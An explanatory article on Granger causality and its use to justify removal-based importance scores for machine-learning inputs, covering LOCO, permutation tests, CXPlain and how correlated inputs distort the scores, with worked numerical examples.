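# Testing whether a prediction needs an input: Granger-style removal tests and correlated variables

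## From forecasting time series to explaining a model's prediction

A removal test scores an input to a predictive model by how much the prediction error rises when a tester takes that input away. Suppose a model estimates house prices from floor area, location and age. The tester withholds the location, measures how much worse the estimates become, and reports the difference as the importance of location. Researchers apply these tests to tables, images, graphs and text, mostly to explain why a trained model produced its output. Several researchers justify the procedure with a definition of causality that the British econometrician Clive Granger (1934–2009) wrote for time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as monthly inflation. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, trace the idea to Granger's study of a paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and attribute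 its popularity to how easily economists could apply it.

### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed that a series X causes a series Y if Y can be predicted more accurately with all available information than with the same information minus X. Economists now say that X "Granger-causes" Y, to distinguish this from everyday causation.

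The formal version compares two variances. Let U stand for all the information in the universe up to the moment before the prediction, and let σ²(Y | U) stand for the variance of the error that the best predictor of Y makes when it uses U. The variance measures how widely the errors scatter around their average. Then X Granger-causes Y if

σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X).

Nobody has U, and Granger called this part of the definition "completely unreal". His working version replaces the universe with a chosen set of series. If the set holds only X and Y, the comparison becomes

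σ²(Y | past of Y and past of X) < σ²(Y | past of Y).

Both forecasts being compared use the past of Y. X therefore has to add information that Y's history does not already contain, and merely moving along with Y is not enough.

In 1980 Granger restated the definition in terms of probabilities. In the version quoted in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy* (Maziarz, 2015), X causes Y if including X in the available information changes the probability that the next value of Y falls in some range. This is broader than the variance version. For example, news that makes a share price more volatile without shifting its expected value changes the probabilities but does not make forecasts of the price more accurate.

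### The F-test on a small example

These variances can only be estimated from real data, and an estimate can fall by chance. The usual check is to fit two regressions, one with the past of X and one without it, and test whether the error drops by more than chance would produce. Each regression predicts Y as a weighted sum of past values, with weights chosen to minimize the total squared error.

Take an invented case: does rainfall help to predict the water level of a reservoir? There are 105 usable weeks of data.

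| Regression | Inputs | Coefficients | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | a constant; the level one and two weeks earlier | 3 | 120 |
| Full | the same, plus rainfall one and two weeks earlier | 5 | 100 |

The fall from 120 to 100 proves little by itself. A least-squares fit never gets worse on its own data when it gains an input, and even a column of random numbers would usually trim the sum a little. The F-statistic, which Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, sets out for this purpose, divides the drop per added coefficient by the remaining error per spare observation:

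F = [(120 − 100) / (5 − 3)] / [100 / (105 − 5)] = 10 / 1 = 10.

MathWorld's *Granger Causality* writes the null hypothesis as β₁ = … = βₚ = 0, meaning that every coefficient on the past of X is zero. If the coefficients on past rainfall were all zero and the usual regression assumptions held, F would exceed 3.09 about one time in twenty and would reach 10 about one time in nine thousand. The tester therefore rejects the null and concludes that rainfall Granger-causes the water level, relative to these two series. If the sum of squares had fallen only to 118, F would have been 0.85, and under the null F exceeds that value 43 per cent of the time.

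The F-test checks whether X helps. Adedayo measures how much it helps using a formula from Geweke (1982), the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances, which here is ln(120/100) = 0.18. Removal tests on machine-learning models also mostly report how much an input helps.

The regression version of the test normally uses linear models, so a failure to reject the null does not rule out a nonlinear dependence, as Maziarz points out. Most users also run the test on the same data they used to fit the regressions. Hendry and Teräsvirta report that this disappointed Granger, who had meant the test to involve forecasting on data not used to fit the models.

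### What the definition assumes

To infer causation from better prediction, Granger had to assume that the set of series contains all the relevant information and that the cause precedes the effect.

A falling barometer precedes a storm and helps to predict it, but does not cause it. Henschen uses this example in *Causality and probability* to illustrate a spurious cause. Air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, so the barometer adds nothing for someone who already knows the pressure. Air pressure is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates a misleading association between them. Granger warned in 1969 that if the chosen set of series omits one that causes both X and Y, X may appear to cause Y.

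Henschen recounts that in 1972 the economist Christopher Sims tested two variables and found that the money supply Granger-causes gross national product, and not the other way round. When Sims later added domestic prices and interest rates and used twelve past values of each series, the result disappeared, and money accounted for only 4 per cent of the variance in national product. Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, explains how a proxy can produce a misleading result. If Y depends on an omitted series and X happens to correlate closely with that series, X appears to cause Y. Hendry concludes that dropping a variable's past tests its relevance only within the chosen set, and cannot reveal causes unless the set can be proven to include all variables.

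Time order can also mislead. Maziarz imagines companies that foresee inflation and buy stock before prices rise. The coming inflation is the reason for the purchases, but the purchases happen first, so a test based on time order gets the causal direction backwards.

### Carrying the definition over to a trained model

Machine-learning researchers measure error with a loss, a number that grows as a prediction moves away from the truth. The loss is usually the squared difference for quantities and the cross-entropy for categories. The cross-entropy for a single case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct category, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and 0.5 gives 0.693.

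With a loss in hand, Granger's comparison turns into a subtraction. Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, who described the link between Granger causality and the importance of inputs as previously unreported, defined the contribution of input i as

Δεᵢ = (loss without input i) − (loss with all inputs).

If withholding one input lowers the probability of the correct category from 0.9 to 0.5, that input scores 0.693 − 0.105 = 0.588. They acknowledged that the arithmetic was old and that researchers already did much the same in ablation studies, which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. The causal interpretation was new, and it requires Granger's assumptions.

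Schwab and Karlen (2019) supplied the defence in *CXPlain*, which goes on to train a second model to predict such scores. They concede that observational data cannot in general verify either assumption, but argue that a trained model needs no such verification because both assumptions hold by construction. The inputs always come before the output because the computer calculates the output from them. The set of inputs is complete because, on deterministic hardware and software, nothing else affects the output.

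This seems right as an argument about the model's output. The tester is in a better position than Granger, who could only observe an economy, because the tester can change one input and rerun the model with everything else the same. The first difficulty is working out what the score measures.

The score measures error, which depends on the true answer as well as the output. Suppose the model predicts that a house will sell for 310,000 when it has the building's age and 290,000 when it does not, and the house sells for 300,000. The age changed the output by 20,000, but the error is 10,000 either way, so the age scores zero. Schwab and colleagues draw this distinction when they compare their score with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages an input's contribution over all combinations of the other inputs. They describe Shapley values as dividing up the output, whereas the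 Granger-style score divides up the reduction in error. They also credit this change of definition with greatly reducing computation, because it, unlike Shapley values, needs only one extra predictor per input instead of one for every subset of inputs. With 20 inputs, that means 20 extra predictors instead of more than a million. But the reduction comes from removing each input only from the full set, and a test that measured changes in the output the same way would need just as few predictors.

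Granger also compared two predictors, each the best available for the information it receives. That corresponds to refitting, where the tester trains a second model without the input. Schwab and Karlen use fixed-model removal, which leaves the trained model unchanged and blanks the input, for example with a zero or its average value. A model that wasn't trained with such blanks may make errors for that reason alone, and neither the order of computation nor the completeness of the inputs affects those errors.

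### No order among the inputs

A more serious gap concerns inputs that overlap. The standard measure of overlap between two variables is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the variables rise together exactly along a straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls exactly along a straight line as the other rises. The square of the correlation is the share of one variable's variance that a straight-line prediction from the other removes. If floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.9, predicting one from the other removes 81 per cent of its variance.

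Floor area provides much of the same information about a house's price as the number of rooms. If the inputs had an order, it would be natural to credit each one with whatever it adds to those before it. Schwab and Karlen's argument places all the inputs before the output but doesn't order the inputs themselves. The model receives floor area and the number of rooms together. The division of credit depends on which is counted first, and their argument gives no reason to choose either order.

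Granger had already encountered this problem. In his example, a hidden series A drives Y, and two other series, X and Z, each record A with some noise. If the set includes only one of X and Z, that one causes Y. If it includes both, he wrote, neither causes Y, although their sum would. Strictly, this holds only if X and Z are exact copies. If their noise is independent, the two together predict Y better than either alone, so removing one slightly reduces accuracy. Granger's remedy was to widen the set to include A, which removes the paradox.

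That remedy is unavailable for a trained model. The set of inputs is complete because nothing else can affect the output, so there is no A to add. The 1980 restatement handles the problem by assumption. Under one of the axioms Maziarz lists, the available information contains nothing redundant, so any variable that is an exact function of others is dropped beforehand. Schwab and Karlen work from the two 1969 assumptions and do not mention this axiom. Adopting it would remove only variables that are exact functions of others, so floor area and number of rooms would both stay in.

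### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Moving the test from time series to models also changes what "cause" means. Suppose someone trains a model to forecast storms from barometer readings alone. Removing the readings ruins the forecast, so we can correctly conclude that they caused the model's accuracy, but smashing the barometer would not stop a storm. Schwab and Karlen state that their scores are causal only in the sense that an input improved the model's predictive performance, and that the scores do not indicate a causal relation between the same variables in the real world. The confounders that Sims worried about therefore no longer undermine a claim about the model, but they can still undermine a claim about money and national product.

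### Graphs and message passing

The same defence extends to graph neural networks (GNNs), which make predictions from a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges, such as atoms connected by bonds. A GNN works by message passing, in which every node updates its numbers in each round by combining them with its neighbours' numbers. For example, three nodes in a chain, A–B–C, might start with the values 0, 3 and 6, and each round might replace every node's value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. After one round A is 1.5 and B is 3, so after two rounds A is 2.25. If C starts at 12 instead, A is still 1.5 after one round, but B is 5, so A is 3.25 after two. C therefore takes two rounds to affect A. A real GNN also multiplies the values by learned weights between rounds, but influence still travels one edge per round. The part of the graph that can influence a prediction is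 called its computation graph. For a prediction about A, the computation graph is A and B after one round and the whole chain after two.

In *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Lin, Lan and Li (2021) justify using Granger's definition on the grounds that the computation graph fully determines the prediction and therefore contains all the relevant information. The complete set of inputs does the same for a table. They also warn that edges and nodes are correlated, and that applying Granger causality to them directly may detect causal relations that do not exist.

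### Necessity and sufficiency

"This input matters" can mean that the input is necessary for the prediction or that it is sufficient. If a box has one lock and two identical keys, either key is sufficient to open it, so neither is necessary. If the box has two different locks, each with its own key, losing either key leaves it shut, so each key is necessary but not sufficient alone.

An input is necessary to a model's prediction if removing it, while keeping all the others, worsens or changes the prediction. A group of inputs is sufficient if keeping only that group does not worsen or change the prediction. Granger's comparison removes X and keeps everything else, so it tests necessity, as does every removal test modelled on it.

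Researchers do not always distinguish necessity from sufficiency. Lin and colleagues score an edge by deleting it from the computation graph and recording the rise in loss, which tests necessity. They then look for a small set of edges, an explanatory subgraph, and write that Granger causality would in principle hold if the subgraph alone gave the same prediction as the whole graph, which is a condition of sufficiency. High scores on the deletion test do not guarantee sufficiency, and low scores do not rule it out. In the example of the identical keys, removing either key alone makes no difference, so both score zero even though either one opens the box. A tester who discarded both because of their scores could no longer open it.

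## Running the test on tables and images

Anyone who runs a removal test must choose which model to test, what to measure its errors against, how to remove an input, and whether to remove inputs one at a time or in groups. Two testers with the same model and data can get different scores, even with opposite signs, if they make different choices.

### One trained model or the information in the data

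Fixed-model removal suits a bank that wants to know whether its loan model relies on postcodes, because the question is about one trained model. For a hospital that is thinking of dropping an expensive blood test, refitting is the better choice, because it shows whether a model trained without the result would predict as well.

Write f for the trained model, x for the inputs of one case, y for the true answer and L for the loss. Both versions of the test average a difference in loss over a set of test cases:

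Fixed-model removal: Δᵢ = average of [L(y, f(x̃ᵢ)) − L(y, f(x))]

Refitting: Δᵢ = average of [L(y, f₋ᵢ(x₋ᵢ)) − L(y, f(x))]

In the first formula, x̃ᵢ is the case with a substitute value for input i. In the second, x₋ᵢ is the case without input i, and f₋ᵢ is a second model trained by the same procedure on the same training data minus that column. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines both versions this way, except that its fixed-model version always draws the substitute conditional on the other inputs.

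The refitting version is LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out" (statisticians often call an input a covariate). Lei and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, using the absolute error as the loss. They split the data in two, train both models on the first part, and compare the errors on the second. Granger had wanted this kind of fresh data for his own test.

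Lei and colleagues tried LOCO on 200 simulated observations with 500 inputs, only five of which affected the outcome. On half of the data they trained a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It kept the five relevant inputs and 12 others. They then retrained without each of these 17 in turn and compared errors on the other half of the data. Their interval estimates for the median rise in error lay well above zero for the five relevant inputs and around zero for the other 12. This was an easy case because they generated all 500 inputs independently of one another.

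The same subtraction works for a single case, before any averaging. In another simulation, with 1,000 cases and six inputs, one input affected the outcome only when it was negative. The method flagged inputs as important mainly in the regions where they had a clear effect, which an average over all cases would have hidden.

Refitting comes closer than fixed-model removal to measuring the information in the data, but it still compares two particular trained models. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives an ideal version, which compares the expected loss of the true regression function with all the inputs and without input i. With squared error, these are the best possible predictors, so this is Granger's comparison again. The ideal score cannot be negative, because the best predictor could ignore a useless input, but an estimated score can. Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*,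 treat LOCO as a measure of how much an input contributes to a trained model, and distinguish this from its importance in the population that the data come from. On this reading, a negative score means that training without the input gives a more accurate model.

### The true label or the model's own output

The formulas above compare the model's output with the true answer. A tester can instead compare the model's outputs before and after removal, without using the true answer. The two comparisons usually agree when the classifier's prediction is correct, but they can give opposite results when it is wrong.

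Suppose a smudge closes the open side of a handwritten 3, and a classifier gives a 0.9 probability that the image is an 8 and a 0.1 probability that it is a 3. Blanking the smudge changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

| Reference | Loss with the smudge | Loss without it | Score of the smudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label, 3 | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 | −ln 0.4 = 0.92 | −1.39 |
| Model's own answer, 8 | −ln 0.9 = 0.11 | −ln 0.6 = 0.51 | +0.41 |

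Both scores are correct. The smudge made the prediction worse, and it was also a reason the classifier answered 8. Someone looking for the cause of errors needs the first score, and someone explaining a decision to the person it affects needs the second.

When a model predicts a quantity, scoring an input against the true value and scoring it against the model's own output can give different results even if the model is not badly wrong. In the earlier example, removing the age of the house changed the estimate but not the size of the error. Measured against its own output, the model has no error before the removal, so no input can score below zero and the test cannot detect a harmful one.

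The test also requires the true label. *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, a documentation page for the popular explanation library SHAP, recommends explaining the loss for debugging and monitoring, and notes that the user must supply labels. A bank deciding on a loan does not yet have the label, because it does not know whether the applicant will repay.

A few methods measure something else. *High-Dimensional Inference Based on the Leave-One-Covariate-Out LASSO Path* (2020) refits a lasso without one input and scores that input by how much the coefficients change over the whole range of penalty strengths.

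### What to put in the input's place

A tester who refits the model can delete the column. Most trained models need a value in every column, so a tester who keeps the model fixed has to supply a substitute, usually zero, the column's average, a value from another case, or several such values in turn.

The choice can change the score a great deal. Imagine a model that predicts a building's daily heating energy as 200 − 8 × the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius. On four days the temperature is 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees, and the model is exactly right on all four, so the loss before removal is zero and the score is the mean squared error after removal.

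| Substitute | Temperatures given to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5,600 |
| Average | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 | 2,000 |
| One possible shuffle | 15, 10, 5, 0 | 8,000 |
| Another shuffle | 5, 0, 15, 10 | 1,600 |
| Mean over all 24 shuffles | (varies) | 4,000 |

Zero is a poor substitute here because it is a real temperature, and the coldest of the four. *CXPlain* allows zeros only where zero has no special meaning, and otherwise suggests the average over the data set. The documentation for the CXPlain code describes zero as a sensible default for tables and images. For a table, zero is safest after standardising, which shifts every column's average to zero and so makes the two substitutes identical.

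Replacing an input with its average can give the model a value that never appears in the training data, and the model's output for that value may mean little. For example, if 30 per cent of customers have a mortgage, the average of that yes/no column is 0.3.

Shuffling a column avoids this, because each case receives a real value from that column. Leo Breiman used this permutation test in his 2001 work on random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. In the heating example, its average score is exactly twice the score from using the mean, because the error now reflects variation in both the true temperature and the substitute. A single shuffle of these four days can give anything from 0 to 8,000, so testers repeat the shuffle and average the scores. With thousands of cases, the scores vary much less between shuffles.

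Resampling draws several values from the column for each case, runs the model on each and averages the outputs before calculating the loss. For the heating model, the loss approaches 2,000 as the number of draws grows, the same loss as substituting the average temperature, because the model is linear. The two methods give different losses for a model with curves or thresholds. Refitting the heating model without temperature, its only input, would also give 2,000, because its best prediction would be 140 every day.

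Shuffling and resampling can produce impossible combinations, such as a nine-room house with the floor area of a studio flat. One remedy is to draw the substitute conditional on the other inputs.

In images, a pixel value of zero is usually black. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shows bright strokes on a black background. Blacking out part of an 8 erases the stroke, but blacking out the gap on the left side of a 3 changes nothing because it is already black. The gap therefore gets an importance score of zero, although it distinguishes the 3 from an 8. Words are easier to remove from some models. To explain a model that classified short messages by counting their words, Schwab and Karlen simply deleted each word.

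### Single inputs or groups

A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and blacking out one is unlikely to change a classifier's output much. Schwab and Karlen therefore removed square patches, 16 pixels wide on photographs and 2 pixels wide on 28-by-28-pixel digits. Both kinds of image have 196 patches at these sizes, so scoring an image takes 197 runs of the model, one for the whole image and one for each removed patch. Using patches makes the map of scores coarser, because every pixel in a patch gets the same score.

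Columns of a table can also belong together. Tables often record district as several yes/no columns, one per district, and blanking one of them can leave the district deducible from the rest. Schwab and colleagues sorted 585 inputs for predicting demand for prescription medicines into six groups, including past demand, regional weather and online searches. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that LOCO can leave out several inputs at once without conceptual difficulty.

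A group's score is generally not the sum of its members' scores. For example, if two identical keys open a box, removing either one scores zero because the other still works, but removing both leaves the box locked, so the pair scores above zero.

### The family of removal-based methods

Researchers invented many of these procedures separately and under different names. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 methods that work by removing inputs, and described each by how it removes them, what model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. These three choices can be combined freely, and the researchers built and compared more than 60 methods that use new combinations.

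The table gives their classification of some of the methods closest to Granger's comparison, with two others for contrast.

| Method | How it removes an input | What it measures | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | Trains a separate model | Loss against the labels, over a data set | Removes one input from the full set |
| Permutation test | Substitutes values from the column | Loss against the labels, over a data set | Removes one input from the full set |
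| Occlusion | Zeros | The model's output for one case | Removes one input from the full set |
| CXPlain | Zeros | Loss on one case | Removes one input from the full set |
| Univariate predictors | Trains separate models | Loss against the labels, over a data set | Adds one input to an empty set |
| SHAP | Substitutes values, conditionally or not | The model's output for one case | Shapley value |

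The first four methods test whether an input is necessary. Univariate predictors test whether it is sufficient, because each model receives only that input. SHAP averages the input's contribution over every subset of the other inputs, from none of them to all of them.

The classification helps explain why two methods disagree. Occlusion and CXPlain blank the same patch of an image in the same way, so if they rank the patches differently, the difference must come from how they measure the effect. Covert and colleagues also argue that the only way to remove inputs that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average over values drawn conditional on the remaining inputs. Other methods they list blur part of an image or fill it in with a generative model.

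### How CXPlain works

CXPlain calculates removal scores for the training data and then trains a second model to predict them. The second model can explain new cases quickly and without labels.

The test begins with the loss on one case, measured with all the inputs and then without each input in turn. Suppose the loss is 0.20 with all three inputs, 0.50 without the first, 0.30 without the second and 0.20 without the third.

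| Input removed | Loss | Rise in loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each share is a rise in loss divided by the total of the rises, 0.40. The shares put all cases on one scale but discard the size of the effect. Rises of only 0.0003 and 0.0001 would give the same shares, so a tester should keep the raw rises as well.

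The second model, the explanation model, receives the inputs of a case and outputs one share for each. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the calculated shares ωᵢ and the predicted shares âᵢ:

KL = sum of ωᵢ × ln(ωᵢ / âᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match and positive otherwise. If the explanation model predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the example, the divergence is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.3) + 0 = 0.12. The last term is zero because the calculated share is zero.

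Calculating the targets takes p + 1 runs of the original model per training case, where p is the number of inputs or groups. For 10,000 images with 196 patches each, that is about two million runs, but the original model does not need retraining. Schwab and Karlen point out that a tester who has the labels, as developers usually do, can use the calculated shares directly and skip the second model.

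To estimate uncertainty, they use bootstrapping. They draw several random samples from the training set, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and train an explanation model on each sample. The median of the models' predictions is the score, and their spread gives an interval. If five models predict shares of 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.81 for an input, its score is 0.75. The interval covers only the uncertainty in learning to predict the shares. All the explanation models learn from shares computed with the same original model and the same way of blanking inputs, so if zero was a bad substitute, the score will be misleading even when the interval is narrow.

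### Negative differences

Schwab and Karlen describe the shares as lying between 0 and 1, but that holds only if no removal lowers the loss, and they give no rule for when one does. Suppose that removing the third input lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.10. The differences are then 0.30, 0.10 and −0.10, which add up to 0.30, so the shares are 1.00, 0.33 and −0.33. The Kullback–Leibler formula is then undefined because it requires the logarithm of a negative number. If the differences add up to zero, the shares themselves are undefined, and if they add up to less than zero, helpful inputs get negative shares and harmful ones get positive shares.

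Negative differences will occur in practice, most often on cases the model gets wrong, like the smudged 3. A tester could set them to zero, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0 and makes a harmful input look useless. Taking absolute values gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which makes the harmful third input look as helpful as the second. Setting them to zero seems less misleading for training the explanation model, provided the tester also reports the raw signed differences.

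### The attentive mixture of experts

CXPlain developed from the attentive mixture of experts, the model for which Schwab and colleagues first proposed their Granger-style score. This earlier model makes predictions and explains them at the same time. Each input or group of inputs has its own small neural network, called an expert, which receives only that input or group. Further networks take the internal states of all the experts and assign each expert a weight, aᵢ, with the weights adding up to one. The prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' contributions, a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₚcₚ, and the weights serve as the importance scores.

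Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the weights reflect importance. When Schwab and colleagues trained such a model to distinguish five types of cancer using the activity of 100 genes, it put all the weight on a single gene for each type.

They therefore added a second goal to the training. One auxiliary predictor receives the internal states of all the experts, and p others each receive all but one. The target for expert i's weight is the rise in error without that expert, divided by the sum of the rises for all experts. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls how much the training rewards matching these targets rather than predicting accurately. As in CXPlain, the division is unguarded and there is no rule for negative differences.

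This is closer to refitting than CXPlain is, because every auxiliary predictor is trained without its missing input. CXPlain omits this training so that it can work with any model.

As intended, the second goal made the weights match their targets more closely. On the data about prescription demand from general practices in England, the squared correlation between weights and targets was 0.84 with the second goal and 0.19 without it. But the second goal also reduced accuracy. The average percentage error was 33.85 with it, 33.08 without it and 32.87 for an ordinary neural network. On the cancer data, 2.16 per cent of the model's answers were wrong, against 1.10 per cent for an ordinary network. Users would have to accept this loss of accuracy to get the built-in explanations.

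Schwab and colleagues also searched the medical literature for evidence on the ten genes that each method ranked highest. They found support for all ten of the attentive mixture's genes, eight each for SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of a case), and two for the mixture without the second goal. A random forest's own importance measure also scored ten out of ten, so the new method did no better than that measure on this check.

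### Experiments on digits and photographs

In 2019 Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two classifiers. One told 8s from 3s in MNIST and was right on 99.85 per cent of test images. The other told gorillas from zebras in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and was right on 96.73 per cent.

They took 100 test images for each task and ranked the pixels with each explanation method. They then masked the highest-ranked pixels, 10 per cent of the digit or 30 per cent of the photograph, and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier gives. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.50, the log odds drop by 4.6. A larger drop means the method found pixels that mattered more to the classifier.

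On the digits, the best version of CXPlain performed about as well as DeepSHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values for neural networks. This version used a U-net, a network designed to label the regions of an image, and did significantly better than a version with a plain network. On the photographs, CXPlain significantly outperformed LIME, its strongest competitor there. CXPlain was also much faster than LIME and SHAP, which each ran the classifier on 10,000 altered copies of every image. However, the timings exclude CXPlain's preparation, which involved computing the training targets and then training the U-net. The training alone took 499 seconds for the digits and 372 seconds for the photographs, so CXPlain saves time overall only when there are many images to explain.

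In a similar, earlier test on digits, the attentive mixture roughly matched SHAP on the fall in log odds. It needed 3 seconds of processor time for 100 images, compared with 982 for SHAP and 2,063 for LIME.

The masking benchmark probably favours CXPlain somewhat. CXPlain learns from how masking a patch changes the loss, and the benchmark measures how masking many pixels changes the output. A method that predicts the effects of masking well should therefore score well, even if masking is a poor way to remove information. The digit task also suited masking with zeros, because the test images were 8s and darkening some of an 8's strokes turns it into a 3.

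Schwab and Karlen compared CXPlain's uncertainty estimates with the errors in its ranking of the most important pixels. The intervals tended to be wider where the ranking was further off, so a wide interval is a useful warning that the ranking may be wrong. This correlation appeared even with five bootstrap models and was stronger with 100.

### Making refitting cheaper

Testing 100 inputs with LOCO means training 101 models, which is easy for linear regressions and very expensive for large neural networks.

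One way to avoid this is to train an ensemble that already contains the necessary models. Suppose a tester trains 1,000 small models, each on a random selection of cases and a random 20 of the 100 columns, and averages their predictions. For any given column, about 800 of the models will not have used it, and the average of their predictions can stand in for a model refitted without that column. Cheng and Zheng explain that such ensembles, which draw small random "minipatches" of rows and columns, also do not need separate test data, because the models that did not train on a case can predict it.

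The method loses accuracy when few columns matter. If 5 of 500 columns carry all the information and each small model gets 10 at random, about 90 per cent of the models get none of the five. Cheng and Zheng therefore build on a scheme that draws columns more often if they scored well in the previous round. In simulations with 200 cases, this predicted substantially better than uniform sampling, and the gain was bigger with 500 columns than with 50. The scores still describe the ensemble, so they do not help someone who has to explain a different model.

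Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping*, offer a shortcut for models that learn in small steps, such as neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees (sequences of trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones). They start from the full model instead of from scratch:

1. Train the full model, keeping a quarter of the data aside.
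2. Replace the input under test with its average in every case.
3. Continue training the full model on the altered data, and check its error regularly on a validation set, a portion of the data that it does not train on.
4. Stop when the validation error has not improved for a set number of rounds.
5. Calculate the rise in squared error on the quarter kept aside.

Without steps 3 and 4, this would be fixed-model removal with the average as the substitute. The extra training lets the model adapt to the loss of the input. It is short because the full model is usually a better starting point than random weights. Sun and Raskutti prove that, under their assumptions, the result approaches the ideal reduced model as the amount of data grows. For neural networks the proof requires very wide layers, and for boosted trees it covers a simplified algorithm.

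They compared the shortcut with fixed-model removal on simulated data where the correct score is known. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The first input had a weight of 1.5 and a correlation of ρ with the second. The first input's correct score is 1.5² × (1 − ρ²), which is 2.25 when the two inputs are uncorrelated and 0.81 when their correlation is 0.8. As the correlation rose, fixed-model removal increasingly overestimated the score, while the shortcut stayed accurate for both types of model.

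The shortcut also saves time where a method needs many refits. In a simulation with ten inputs, it computed Shapley values two to three times faster than full retraining and came closer to the retrained values than fixed-model removal did. But it still needs at least one round of training per input, so an image with 196 patches would need at least 196 rounds.

Sun and Raskutti then used 7,384 hourly records from a gas turbine in Turkey to test which of nine sensor readings matter for predicting nitrogen oxide emissions. The shortcut again came close to full retraining, and fixed-model removal often gave higher scores. But refitting generally gave the sensors low scores, because the readings are highly correlated and the others can largely make up for a missing one. They therefore used Shapley values instead, which ranked turbine inlet temperature clearly first.

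## How correlated inputs distort the scores

Sun and Raskutti traced the low scores of their gas-turbine sensors under refitting to the correlation between the readings. In a fixed-model test, correlation can also make an input that adds nothing appear useful, and it makes many of the altered cases unlike any real case.

### Shared information disappears under refitting

Suppose that Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise. Both inputs have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is r. The noise is independent of them and has variance σ². The best model with both inputs then has a mean squared error of σ², and the LOCO score of X₁ follows in four steps:

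1. Without X₁, the refitted model can only estimate it from X₂. The best straight-line estimate is rX₂.
2. The refitted model therefore predicts Y as X₂ + rX₂, or (1 + r)X₂.
3. Its error is X₁ − rX₂ plus the noise. The variance of X₁ − rX₂ is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r², so the mean squared error is 1 − r² + σ².
4. Subtracting the full model's error, σ², leaves a score of 1 − r².

By symmetry, X₂ has the same score. If the tester removes both inputs, the model can only predict the average, and the error rises by the variance of X₁ + X₂, which is 2 + 2r.

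| Correlation r | Weight on X₂ after refitting | Score of X₁ alone | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

In the bottom row, each input looks almost useless, but together they account for everything predictable about Y. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) point out in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that the pair's score cannot be calculated from the two individual scores.

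*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) gives the general formula for a linear model. The LOCO score of an input is its squared weight, β², times the variance that remains after predicting the input from all the others. If X₁ had a weight of 10 and a correlation of 0.99 with another input, it would score 100 × 0.02, or about 2. That is only twice the score of an independent input with a weight of 1.

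The distortion depends on how well all the other inputs together predict the one under test, so a table of pairwise correlations can miss it. Suppose a data set contains a household's total spending and its spending in each of ten categories, which vary independently and with equal variance. The total has a correlation of only 0.32 with each category, but it is their sum, so removing it loses no information and it scores zero.

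Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect "correlation distortion". They accept that the zero is technically correct, because the model does not need the input, but expect users to conclude wrongly that the outcome does not depend on it. They also dispute that Shapley values solve the problem. If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, Shapley values split the credit equally whether Y depends only on X₁ or only on X₂, so the input with no effect receives half the credit.

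Whether a low score is a fault depends on what the score is used for. *Disentangled Feature Importance* treats a low score as appropriate for someone choosing which measurements to collect or keep, since a redundant measurement adds cost without improving accuracy. Such a score is less suitable for a biologist who wants to know which genes carry a signal. Genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, and each can score near zero because the others make up for its removal.

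### The same weakness in Granger causality

Granger's test for time series also compares a full model with a refitted one, and correlation lowers its scores in the same way. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derived the size of the effect. Their simplest case has two series, in which y influences x but x does not influence y:

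next x = a·x + c·y + noise

next y = b·y + noise

They first measure how strongly x responds to a typical fluctuation in y, compared with the noise in x. This "operator response" is c² × variance of y ÷ variance of the noise in x. They then calculate the Granger score, which is the relative rise in the error variance of the one-step forecast when the forecaster drops y and refits. The two are related by

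Granger score = operator response × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between x and y at the same moment.

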